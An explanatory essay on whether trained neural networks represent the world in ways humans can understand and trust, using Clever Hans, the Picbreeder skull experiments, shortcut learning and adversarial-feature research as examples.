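# Whether Trained Neural Networks Represent the World in Ways Humans Can Understand and Trust

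## What does it mean for a network to represent the world in a way coherent to humans?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Networks recognise faces, translate languages, help to diagnose patients and hold conversations, but the people who build them usually cannot explain how they reach a particular answer. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind all study whether such a network represents the world, and whether it does so in a way that people could follow. Part of the difficulty is that people tend to infer a method from good results, for example by assuming that a program that gives the right totals must be adding.

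Psychologists in Berlin met the same temptation in 1904, over a horse.

### Clever Hans

The horse Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had spent four years teaching him arithmetic with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. For two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten, meaning nine tenths. He also gave dates, spelled words using a numbered chart and identified musical notes, and he did some of this for strangers while his owner was away. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew trainers' tricks, watched for signals and reported that they found none.

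In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) describes the experiments that followed. He mainly asked questions to which nobody present knew the answer. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, without either man hearing the other's number. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the totals. With number cards, he got 8% right when nobody else could see the card and 98% when the questioner knew what was on it. In tests with large blinders, he answered 6% correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner and 89% when he could.

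Hans turned out to be responding to the questioner's posture. After posing a problem, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner unknowingly jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could now get Hans to give whatever answer he chose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14.

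The observers were sensible people, and Hans's answers really had been right. They were misled partly because his mistakes looked like a pupil's. He was often off by one and did worse with large numbers, because questioners lost attention during long counts and jerked their heads too early or too late. He also tapped faster when the answer was large, like a pupil hurrying through a dull job, because von Osten bent lower for large numbers.

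Von Osten also argued that Hans must have grasped what numbers are, because he solved sums he had never practised. Larger numbers have too many combinations for anyone to drill them all, so the horse could not have been reciting memorised pairs. Carl Stumpf, the head of the inquiry, sets out this argument in a supplement to the book. It is quite a good argument against memorised pairs, but it fails to show that Hans did arithmetic, because it overlooks every method that is neither memory nor arithmetic, including the one Hans used.

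### Weights, activations and loss

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a network as many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A weight is a stored number that determines how strongly one unit affects another. A unit's output for a given input is its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

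Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly making small changes that reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the desired one. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) characterises a network by its architecture (which units connect to which), its training objective, and the learning rule that adjusts its weights. None of these specifies what any unit should stand for.

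A single unit can illustrate the process. Suppose it should add 3 and 4, and its two weights start at 0.9 and 1.2. Its output is 0.9 × 3 + 1.2 × 4 = 7.5, so if the loss is the square of the error, it is 0.25. One training step of a typical small size changes the weights to 0.87 and 1.16, which brings the output to 7.25 and the loss to about 0.06. The answer has improved, but the first weight has moved further from 1, the value it would need in a unit that adds any two numbers. Because the loss measures only the error in the output, this example could not pull the weight back toward 1, though more examples would.

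Researchers have two main tools for looking inside. A probe is a small model that they train to read a chosen quantity from the network's activations. A causal intervention changes activations on purpose, to see whether the output changes as an interpretation predicts. Pfungst's work has a rough counterpart to each. He and his colleagues first used stop-watches to find out whether the head-jerk came before the horse stopped. With two of the questioners it did in most trials. With von Osten, whose movements were the slightest, the timings were much muddier. What removed the doubt was making the movement deliberately and watching the horse obey it. (Probes and interventions can both mislead, in ways that take some care to guard against.)

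### Carrying information, being used, being wrong

An activation can go up and down with something in the world without representing it, at least in any sense that helps explain what the network does. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how several fields use the word "representation" and note that, on the loosest definition, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

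On a common account, an internal state of a network represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to do its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these conditions into tests for networks that handle language.

Information counts as a representation only if the system uses it. A rat's brain might carry details about the texture of a maze's walls while the rat finds the cheese without using them. A probe could decode the texture from the rat's brain, but this would show only that the information was available.

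The condition about error is less obvious. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The visual system carries as much information as before, since each place in the room still corresponds to its own pattern of activity. If representing only meant carrying information, that person's vision would contain no mistake. Yet the hand goes to the wrong place, and the natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where the object is.

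Philosophers disagree about whether a definition of representation must mention the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) holds that it need not, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises a different worry, about which standard to judge error by. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next piece of text. If the model completes a sentence with a popular falsehood because sentences like that usually end that way, it has succeeded by the only standard used in its training.

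Baker and colleagues offer a way around this problem that suits questions of trust. Suppose a brain region that responds to faces responds just as strongly to electrical outlets that look like faces. The region correctly indicates "face or outlet" if we judge it only by the information it carries. But once someone specifies that the task is to spot other people, its response to the outlet is an error. This will not satisfy a philosopher who wants a standard that belongs to the system itself, but a person deciding whether to rely on a network can use the task they already have in mind as the standard.

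The condition is also worth keeping because it helps to locate faults. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network whose task depends on whether two faces show the same expression. If the internal state that normally tracks sameness represents two different expressions as the same, that misrepresentation helps to explain why the final answer is wrong, whereas without the condition we could only report the error.

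Hans is a harder case than he looks, because whenever the questioner knew the answer, the horse's perception of the head-jerk carried information about the sum. The jerk came at the seventh tap because 3 and 4 make 7, and Hans used that information. Still, the fourteen taps suggest that he didn't represent the sum. If his internal state was about 3 plus 4, it was badly wrong that time for no reason anyone could give, whereas if it was about the questioner's posture, it was right and the taps were what one would predict.

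### Consistent, familiar, intelligible

Suppose a network does represent something. "Coherent to humans" can still mean several things, and they come apart.

A representation is consistent if, whatever question someone asks, it treats situations as the same whenever they are the same in the respects that matter. Baker and colleagues mention an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its contents only for those with the key. If a bank kept its accounts in such a file, and a program with the key answered every query from it, a customer's balance, her monthly statement and the bank's total deposits would all agree. But the stored digits would be noise to an outsider, and nobody would do accounts with them or be able to predict an answer by studying them. The analogy is imperfect because the bank's staff can unlock the file and find ordinary names and sums, whereas there may be no one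 who holds a key to a network.

A familiar representation is built from variables that people themselves use for the task. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, which is a generous but workable guide. A network can use familiar variables and still be inconsistent and unintelligible. For example, a lending network with internal states for income, debt and age might estimate the same applicant's income as higher when the question concerns a mortgage than when it concerns a car loan. Its weights might also combine the three quantities in so many ways that no loan officer could predict a decision.

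For a representation to be intelligible, someone must be able to explain it well enough for people to predict and check what the network does. It need not resemble the way people think. For example, the horse Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof until the questioner straightened up. People don't do arithmetic this way, and the rule gave inconsistent answers, since 3 plus 4 could come to 7 or 14 depending on when the questioner moved. But Pfungst could state the rule in a few sentences, and anyone who had read them could predict what the horse would do.

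A representation can be coherent in some senses and not others. Computers store 8 as 1000 and add in binary, which is consistent and easy to explain, but people don't add up a shopping bill that way. Familiarity also changes over time. Freiesleben observes that *smartphone* was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and now children learn it. People can get used to a strange variable once someone has explained it, so when checking a network, an unfamiliar variable is a smaller obstacle than an unexplained one.

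### Two ways to add

A program that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 could store all 100 × 100 = 10,000 answers in a lookup table. Another could use the column method that children learn at school. For 47 + 38, it would add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, giving 85. Both programs give the same answer to every sum in this range, so an examiner who tests only these sums cannot tell the programs apart by their answers.

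Then she asks for 100 + 5. The column method gives 105. The table has no row for 100, so its response depends on how its programmer handled such requests. It may return an error, drop the leading digit and give 5, or use the nearest row, 99, and give 104.

The column method also uses a table, containing the 100 sums of two single digits, but it reuses this small table for every column, however long the numbers are. An intervention can show this difference without testing numbers outside the range. Changing one entry in the big table, so that 47 + 38 gives 86, makes exactly one of the 10,000 answers wrong. Changing the small table's entry for 7 + 8 from 15 to 16 makes 199 wrong. There are 100 sums with those digits in the units place and 100 with them in the tens place, but 77 + 88 is in both groups.

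Freiesleben says that a child has learned addition if she can solve a series of moderately difficult new problems, and he allows that this comes in degrees. A lookup table fails that test once the problems fall outside its range. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a system isn't just using a table, but von Osten's experience is a reason not to conclude more than that, since his horse, Clever Hans, answered new arithmetic problems by responding to the questioner's body language.

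Both programs deserve equal trust within the range, as anyone can confirm by checking 10,000 answers. A ticket machine that never handles a number above 99 works just as well with the table. Trusting an output means expecting it to be right over some stated range of inputs, and a complete check of that range is enough to justify that trust. People also need to trust how the program reached the output when they go beyond what they have checked, or when the range is too large to check. People who need a calculator don't know the answer already, and Hans was unreliable with questioners like that. He got at most 10% of answers right with them, compared with between 90% and 100% in the various series of tests where the questioner knew the answer.

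Most tasks that people give to networks have too many possible inputs to check them all. Poldrack takes a greyscale photograph of his cat, with about 1.5 million pixels and 256 possible shades for each, and calculates that there are 256^1,542,984 possible images of that size. That is far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, and too many for any table to hold. He concludes that any system that behaves intelligently in the world must contain states that reflect the world's structure. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle which parts of that structure the states reflect. They could include cues like the movements of von Osten's head, which were a very good guide to the right answer in that courtyard.

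## Why might a network succeed without solving a task as people do?

Wilhelm von Osten could give his horse a carrot for the right number of taps. He couldn't reward the arithmetic behind the taps, because he had no way of seeing whether there was any. People who train neural networks are in a similar position, and the argument that a network can do a task well without doing it as people do starts from there. It has three premises:

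1. Training scores a network's outputs and ignores the steps that produced them.
2. Many different internal computations give the same outputs on the training data.
3. Which of these computations training finds depends on the network's architecture, its learning rule and its data, and not on the limits that shape human thought.

People draw conclusions of very different strength from these premises. The most cautious is that success does not guarantee a human-like representation, meaning one that is familiar and organised roughly as people would organise it. A stronger conclusion is that success is only weak evidence for such a representation. The strongest is that a successful network probably represents its task in a way unlike ours.

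### Many computations, one score

In ordinary training, the loss measures only the error in a network's output. Researchers can also add a penalty that depends on the network's internal activations.

The training data and the loss can leave open which rule a network will follow, which is called underspecification. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives the example of the function |x|, which drops the minus sign from negative numbers. Plotted between −1 and 1, it makes a V. A zigzag that repeats this V forever matches it exactly in that range. If all the training examples lie between −1 and 1, both rules have the same loss, although at x = 2 the V gives 2 and the zigzag gives 0.

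The same thing can happen within a single training run. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) to divide in an arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps round after 96, as a clock does after 12. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. There are 9,312 such problems, and the network trained on half of them. It got at least 99% of that half right in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps. After about 79,000 steps it could do the other half too. Its score on the training problems was nearly the same at step 1,000 and step 79,000, so that score alone could not show that at step 1,000 the network was doing something close to looking up stored answers.

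Testing a network on more inputs narrows the range of mechanisms it might be using, but may never reduce them to one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025), a theoretical paper without experiments, points out that two causal models can make the same predictions about every intervention on the things we can observe and still contain different mechanisms.

A person can keep only a few digits in mind and would find it miserable to memorise 10,000 sums. The column method of addition suits these limits and is easy to teach. A network with enough weights can store all 10,000 sums, and it doesn't have to teach its method to anyone. It's therefore reasonable to expect that people and networks face different pressures, but whether those pressures lead to different results is an empirical question.

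### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture. The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor picked one or more favourites from 15 images, and the site made mutated offspring for the next round. Visitors didn't need a target in mind and could change direction whenever they saw something interesting. Over many generations they found thousands of recognisable images, including a skull.

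Each image came from its own small network, which takes a point's two coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs a colour for that point. Running the network on every point produces the picture. The skull image therefore shows everything the network does across the frame, whereas a single picture from a modern image generator is one of many outputs.

This arrangement also lets researchers make an image for each unit inside the network by colouring every point according to the unit's activation there.

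Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the evolved skull network in ordinary layers, without changing what it computes. They then took the same layered architecture, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of training by small weight changes. After 100,000 steps on all 256 × 256 points, the new network drew a skull that looked the same as the old one. (They used the layered version because gradient descent got stuck on the original wiring in all three attempts.)

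The images of the individual units differed greatly between the two networks. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contained only 24 distinct unit images. In the trained network, most units showed an irregular patchwork of fine detail, and the two sides of the skull did not match until the output layer, after twelve layers of processing.

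The researchers also ran weight sweeps, gradually raising and lowering one weight and redrawing the picture as it changed. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps smeared the picture and broke its symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues report that all its weights behaved this way. They chose which sweeps to show in the paper, though they tried to present both networks at their best and published the full set. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem, while in the trained one, changing the apple's size also changed the stem.

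Kumar and colleagues say the trained networks have a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network splits the information for a single concept into disconnected pieces and uses them separately in different contexts. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*, in which each regularity appears once and independent things stay separate.

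A unified network might use a single weight to set the slope of both arms of the V-shaped function, while a fractured network might use a separate weight for each arm. When all these weights equal 1, both networks draw the same V. Doubling the unified network's weight makes both arms steeper, but doubling one of the fractured network's weights makes the V lopsided. If that weight also moved the bottom of the V, the network would be entangled as well.

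Tests by Kumar and colleagues make it seem much less likely that the trained network has a tidy representation of the skull's symmetry spread over many units, which only the right mixture of their activations would reveal. When they redrew the activations along the directions in which they varied most, they found slightly more order, but far less than in the evolved network. They also swept weights along random directions, which should reveal meaningful changes even if these don't line up with single units, and the contrast between the networks remained. Networks built from the simplest common type of unit were fractured too. The researchers acknowledge that these tests don't rule out every possible mixture.

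Both networks draw the picture well but are organised differently inside, so a good drawing does not guarantee a particular internal organisation. Someone would have to build a lookup table for addition on purpose, but ordinary training produced the untidy network, even though the same architecture could also implement the tidy one.

I am less sure that the skull shows how far networks are from people. Both representations of it come from networks, and an orderly representation need not be a human one. The endless zigzag is as orderly as the V, and Lehman and Stanley note that the same data nearly always has several equally plausible unified representations.

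The weight sweeps also favour the evolved network. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated images, and many of the mutations changed weights, so a network that still drew something attractive after such a change was more likely to leave descendants. The sweeps therefore test the evolved network on something close to what the visitors were selecting for, and the trained network on something its loss never measured. This makes the difference between the networks less surprising, although it is still real.

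Two networks that produce the same pictures may still respond quite differently to further training. Lehman and Stanley retrained networks on part of their inputs, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back again, over many cycles. They then checked whether the networks still behaved correctly on the inputs left out of the retraining. Unified networks forgot substantially less than their fractured counterparts, provided that the variation suited the way the unified networks were organised.

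### How much does a success tell us?

A network's success at a task can be good evidence that it has a human-like representation, even if success doesn't guarantee one. Whether it is good evidence depends on how often networks without such a representation also succeed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 networks have learned a task and 300 of them represent it in a human-like way. A human-like network passes an ordinary test with probability 0.95, and any other network passes with probability 0.90, because there are many other ways to get the answers right. On average, 285 of the 300 human-like networks pass, and so do 630 of the other 700. If a network picked at random passes, the chance that it is human-like is 285 out of 915, or about 0.31, which is only slightly above the 0.30 chance before the test.

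Suppose someone designs a test that networks of the other sort usually fail. For addition, it might use numbers much longer than any in the training data. Say that a human-like network passes with probability 0.90 and any other network with probability 0.20. Of the 915 networks that passed the ordinary test, about 257 human-like ones and 126 others would also pass the new one. For a network that passed the ordinary test, passing the new one raises the chance that it is human-like to 0.67, and failing lowers that chance to about 0.05.

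A long run of ordinary successes could eventually provide as much evidence as that one well-chosen test. In this example it would take 28 further passes, each independent of the rest. Passes are rarely independent. Clever Hans's many right answers, for instance, all depended on the same sort of movement.

The premises support the conclusion that success is weak evidence of human-like representations, but only for some kinds of success. They give reason to think that networks without such representations will often pass ordinary tests, but not that they will pass every test. When a task leaves little room for other methods, passing it is stronger evidence. At the other extreme, the two skull networks give practically the same colour at every point in the frame, so no test of those colours could favour one account of what is inside over the other. Telling the networks apart required looking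 at the units or changing the weights.

The starting figure of 0.30 did not come from the three premises. Someone who started at 0.80 would be above 0.80 after the ordinary test, without making any mistake in the arithmetic. To conclude that a network's representation is probably unlike ours, we need some independent reason to start with a low figure.

### Are trained networks probably unlike us?

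There are vastly more ways to get the right outputs than there are human ways, but this alone doesn't show that a trained network probably uses a non-human one, because training doesn't choose among them at random. If gradient descent strongly favoured human-like computations, the number of alternatives wouldn't matter. The absence of human limits in training is also weak evidence that networks work differently, since people and networks might arrive at the same variables for different reasons, for instance because those variables are the useful ones for the task.

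Thomas makes the stronger claim that training for predictive accuracy systematically produces fractured, entangled representations. If he is right, we have reason to start with low expectations, at least of how networks are organised. But the loss permits many representations, and we can't infer from that which one training will usually reach. Later experiments on the Picbreeder images suggest that it varies.

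Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept a Picbreeder network's sparse pattern of connections, gave the adjustable weights new random values and trained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, some units produced symmetric images, but the result was fragile. They also removed units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, then retrained the rest. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features noticeably clearer. Three standard ways of shrinking a network to the same size did not make the features clearer, so which connections remained mattered more than how many. Depth also mattered, since for each image the network was best organised with a particular number of layers.

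To measure organisation, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly, one at a time, and asked a model that can interpret images whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. Their score is the share of weights that pass this test. I think this measure is rather generous, because a weight that has almost no effect passes as easily as one that neatly opens the skull's mouth. The images of the units are better evidence, although judging them is partly a matter of taste.

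Sheppard and colleagues repeated the butterfly comparison and again found that ordinary gradient descent gave irregular features. They then changed the training by adding a penalty for activations that a second network, with deliberately limited capacity, could not compress and reconstruct. With this penalty, some networks developed more symmetric features and units that picked out the butterfly's main shape. The penalty didn't work from every random starting point, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. Still, gradient descent can find more regular representations of these images when the training rewards them.

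Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later images built on it. The trained network, by contrast, was trained directly on the finished image. Gradient descent itself may not be the main cause, because in earlier work they cite, a similar evolutionary method produced more bloated networks than the originals when it was given a finished Picbreeder image as its target and no human guidance. They extend the idea to language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, whereas children learn arithmetic first. Such a model might develop separate arithmetic shortcuts for use in calculus. This is an interesting guess, but evidence from the skull image can't confirm it.

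All of these experiments used small networks. For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely on other people's studies and a few prompts of their own. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, correctly said that 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers made 9 things, but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. It did this in all three trials. A later OpenAI image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but could not do the same for an ape's hand. Kumar and colleagues take such cases as signs that these models use separate procedures where a single one would work.

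Other explanations are also possible. GPT-3 might have had a single procedure for adding but given it the wrong numbers when the objects were animals. The image generator might have had one way of adding thumbs but a poor representation of ape hands. Three trials of a prompt cannot show which explanation is right.

GPT-4's later success on the animal sum doesn't show whether its adding is fractured either. As Kumar and colleagues say, GPT-4 may have unified its adding, or it may have learned enough separate cases to hide the fracture. But if failures count as evidence for fracture and successes don't count against it, prompts alone can't test the idea, and researchers have to examine the network's internal workings.

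There is decent evidence that ordinary training often gives small networks an untidy organisation on these images. That evidence is far from enough to support the boldest conclusion, that a successful network of any size, on any task, is probably unlike us.

### Simplicity and human text

Some people would start with a higher figure than 0.30, partly because training may favour simple rules, and human concepts may be simple because they fit the world. The division experiment offers some support. Without any added pressure, all eight transformers learned to solve the problems outside their training half, taking a median of 1.255 million steps. With weight decay, which discourages needlessly large weights by pulling them towards zero, the median fell to 98,000 steps. With the best version of Sheppard and colleagues' penalty added, it fell to 8,000. A general solution replaced a memorised one,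 and did so sooner under pressure towards simplicity. The skull network trained for only 100,000 steps, so it too might have become simpler with much longer training.

I think this is a serious reply to anyone who expects networks always to learn messy solutions. It is a less convincing reason to expect human concepts, because which solutions are simple for a network depends on its units, and they may not be the ones a person would find simple. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a unit that computes a sine wave can produce a repeating pattern by itself. For a network full of such units, a repeating wave might be simpler than a V, while a network whose units turn negative numbers into zero can make a V from two of them.

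The shortest description can also leave out what people care about. Kumar and colleagues note that the most compact network for a picture of a skull might have no separate control for the mouth. A single picture shows the mouth in only one position, so separating it from the jaw gains nothing. People who have seen faces talk and chew do separate the two. A network trained on many moving faces might also learn to separate them, but the data would then be partly responsible.

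The other reason for optimism is that language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they might end up with human concepts. In the skull example, however, Kumar and colleagues compare the evolved network to a human brain and the trained network to a language model that learns to copy what the brain produces. The trained network matched every output of the evolved one but acquired almost none of its internal organisation.

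They call this analogy imperfect, and I think it is weakest where language models differ most from the skull network, which was given only finished colours. Human text contains a great deal of intermediate work, such as a pupil's long division or a doctor's reasons for ordering a test. A model that learns to predict such text has to produce the steps as well as the answer. Training therefore pushes it much more strongly to develop states for the quantities that people mention. But those states may still not produce the answer, because a written step is itself an output, and training scores it like any other.

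The analogy is also weak because a general idea of skulls is of little use to a network that draws only one. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether symmetry eventually appears inside it. They think it might, or that the extra examples might just produce more fracture with a lower loss. We would likewise have to measure whether larger models trained on more human data come to share our concepts, since we can't infer that from a network trained on a single skull.

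## Are the unfamiliar features that networks use errors or real patterns?

Training lowers a network's loss using any pattern in the data that helps, so a network can come to rely on properties of its inputs that people would never think to use. Relying on some of these properties is a mistake, but others still predict the right answer in new data, and a few of the world's best chess players may have learned something from them. People tend to regard these properties as mistakes because they often discover them only when the network fails.

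### A metal token on an X-ray

One network learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) explains that the network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system a scan came from, for example by detecting a metal token that appeared on that hospital's scans. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could guess reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia.

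In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, and 80% of the first hospital's scans and 5% of the second's show pneumonia. A network that recognizes the first hospital's scans by a token in the image could label all of them "pneumonia" and all of the second hospital's "healthy". It would be right on 800 + 950 = 1,750 of the 2,000 scans, or 87.5%. At a third hospital, which doesn't use the token, the same network might label every patient healthy.

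Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, and it used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

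More pictures with the old arrangement would never have exposed the problem, because all three rules give the right answer on them. To separate the rules, a tester has to break the link between the shape and the other cues, for instance by moving the shapes or changing their sizes. (The choice of architecture matters too. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, could not have taken this shortcut, because its design prevents it.)

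A feature can be familiar and still be a bad one to rely on. The token and the position of a star are both easy to understand. Anyone can see a metal token, and a radiologist who heard about this one would immediately know what had gone wrong. The token was also a real pattern, because it predicted pneumonia at the original hospitals, but it became an error when people wanted a detector that worked elsewhere.

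Texture is a less clear-cut case. Standard image networks rely heavily on it. Geirhos and colleagues show that these networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Wrinkled grey skin is good evidence of an elephant, and people use it too. The problem is that the networks largely ignore the cat's shape, which is obvious to people.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

Researchers found much subtler features by studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network answer wrongly. A person still sees a dog in an altered photograph of a dog, while the network may label it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alteration often changes something that people don't notice but that does help to tell dogs from cats. Many researchers had previously treated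 such errors as a malfunction.

They defined this precisely for a task with two classes, whose labels *y* are +1 and −1. A feature *f* turns each image *x* into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, which means that *f* tends to be positive for the +1 class and negative for the −1 class. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. Suppose the average is 0.6 for a feature that measures furriness, and small changes to the pixels can lower it by at most 0.1. The average is then still 0.5 in the worst case, so the feature is robust. For a faint pattern in the pixels, the average might be 0.3, and small changes might lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, so that the pattern points to the wrong class. Ordinary training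 uses both features, since both lower the loss.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful but non-robust features. They took a network trained on ordinary images and, keeping its weights fixed, changed the pixels of those images within a small limit so that the network would give each one a label of their choosing. Each altered image went into a new training set under its chosen label, so a photograph that anyone would recognise as a dog could be labelled "cat". They then trained new networks on this set, whose labels look wrong to people, and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

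In one version, they gave each image a random label. In the other, they used a fixed rule, for example labelling every dog "cat" and every cat "ship". The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs from two collections. One of these, CIFAR-10, contains small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
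| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels switched by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The lowest figures in the table are arguably the most impressive. Under the fixed rule, a network could have fitted the whole training set by learning that things shaped like dogs have the label "cat" and things shaped like cats have the label "ship", but it would then have got almost all the ordinary test photographs wrong. A network could score well on those photographs only by learning from the faint changes the researchers had made to the pixels. One that got 43.7% of them right must have learned patterns from those changes that are also present in real cats, dogs and ships.

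Different networks seem to find the same faint patterns in the photographs. An alteration that fools one network often fools others with different architectures. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a set of photographs altered using a single network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the set, as one would expect if the networks were finding the same patterns.

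### How far do the invisible patterns hold?

Later work has qualified this result but not overturned it. Gabriel Goh found that in the version with random labels, robust features could account for a small part of the accuracy, because the alterations had slightly affected them too. This is a poor explanation for the version with the fixed rule, because the visible content of those images mostly leads to wrong answers.

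Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others and could not be used to train a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these examples do not exploit predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in the weights of one particular network. They deserve to be called errors, because the network is responding to something that doesn't predict the label anywhere. The title of the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, is therefore too sweeping. Some adversarial examples are bugs, and researchers can test for this by training another network on them and checking whether it learns anything that works on ordinary photographs.

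The experiment is also limited because its test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. It shows that the faint patterns predict labels within a collection, but not that they would do so in photographs someone else took with another camera. Similarly, if we randomly divided the scans from the original hospitals into a training set and a test set, the hospital tokens would predict pneumonia in both. Geirhos and colleagues list fine, almost invisible patterns among the subtler shortcuts that networks take. The two papers don't really contradict each other on this point, because a pattern can be more than an accident of the training images and still fail to predict labels in images from elsewhere.

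People who want to avoid these features can train a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, which makes it rely less on anything that small changes to the input can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a human preference on the network, and their theoretical analysis shows that it can reduce accuracy. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use. A company that filters abusive images has to expect people to tamper with them, but an astronomer sorting photographs of galaxies doesn't, and might lose information by training the network this way.

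### Artefacts and an actually smart Hans

In response to the experiment with wrong labels, the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of the features may be artefacts, by-products of the way networks process images, and that these may still be useful to science. Red pupils in flash photographs are a familiar artefact, which appears because the flash lights up the back of the eye. But if one of a child's pupils comes out white, it can be a sign of a tumour in that eye, so a doctor who dismissed every odd colour as a camera fault could miss the disease. To use an artefact in this way, people need to know how it arises, because the angle of the flash can also make a pupil look white.

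According to Freiesleben, Buckner is more broadly interested in natural kinds, which are categories, such as the chemical elements, that are supposed to exist regardless of people's purposes. If networks find predictive categories that nobody has thought of, our list of natural kinds may be incomplete or may partly reflect what human eyes are good at. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He cites the success of transfer learning, in which people reuse a network trained on one task for another, as evidence that networks learn human concepts, and adversarial examples as evidence that they don't learn only those. This seems a sensible reading of the evidence, but it doesn't establish the proportions, which could differ greatly between networks.

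Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, considers what happens to science if some non-human features are good ones. The Clever Hans Problem, named after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, occurs when a network succeeds by using subtle features that don't hold beyond its training and test data. Boge calls the opposite case the Actually Smart Hans Problem. Here a network learns from a vast and poorly understood set of data and predicts successfully using features that do hold in new data. But people struggle to recognise these features or can't recognise them at all, and nobody yet has the concepts to understand them.

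He doubts that the network could explain its success to us, because on his account it has no concepts either. It has what he calls functional concept proxies. These are parts of the network that give it abilities people get from concepts, but they sometimes fail in ways a real concept would not. He illustrates what he thinks a concept requires with a borrowed example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. The first dog seems able to combine its representations of individuals and roles in different ways. A proxy might give the right answers in most cases without allowing such recombination.

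Boge's main illustration is AlphaFold2, a system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 competition with about 100 rival methods, two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. Earlier that year, a staff member at the protein-folding game Foldit had said that AlphaFold2's predecessor improved people's ability to predict structures but did not directly increase their understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

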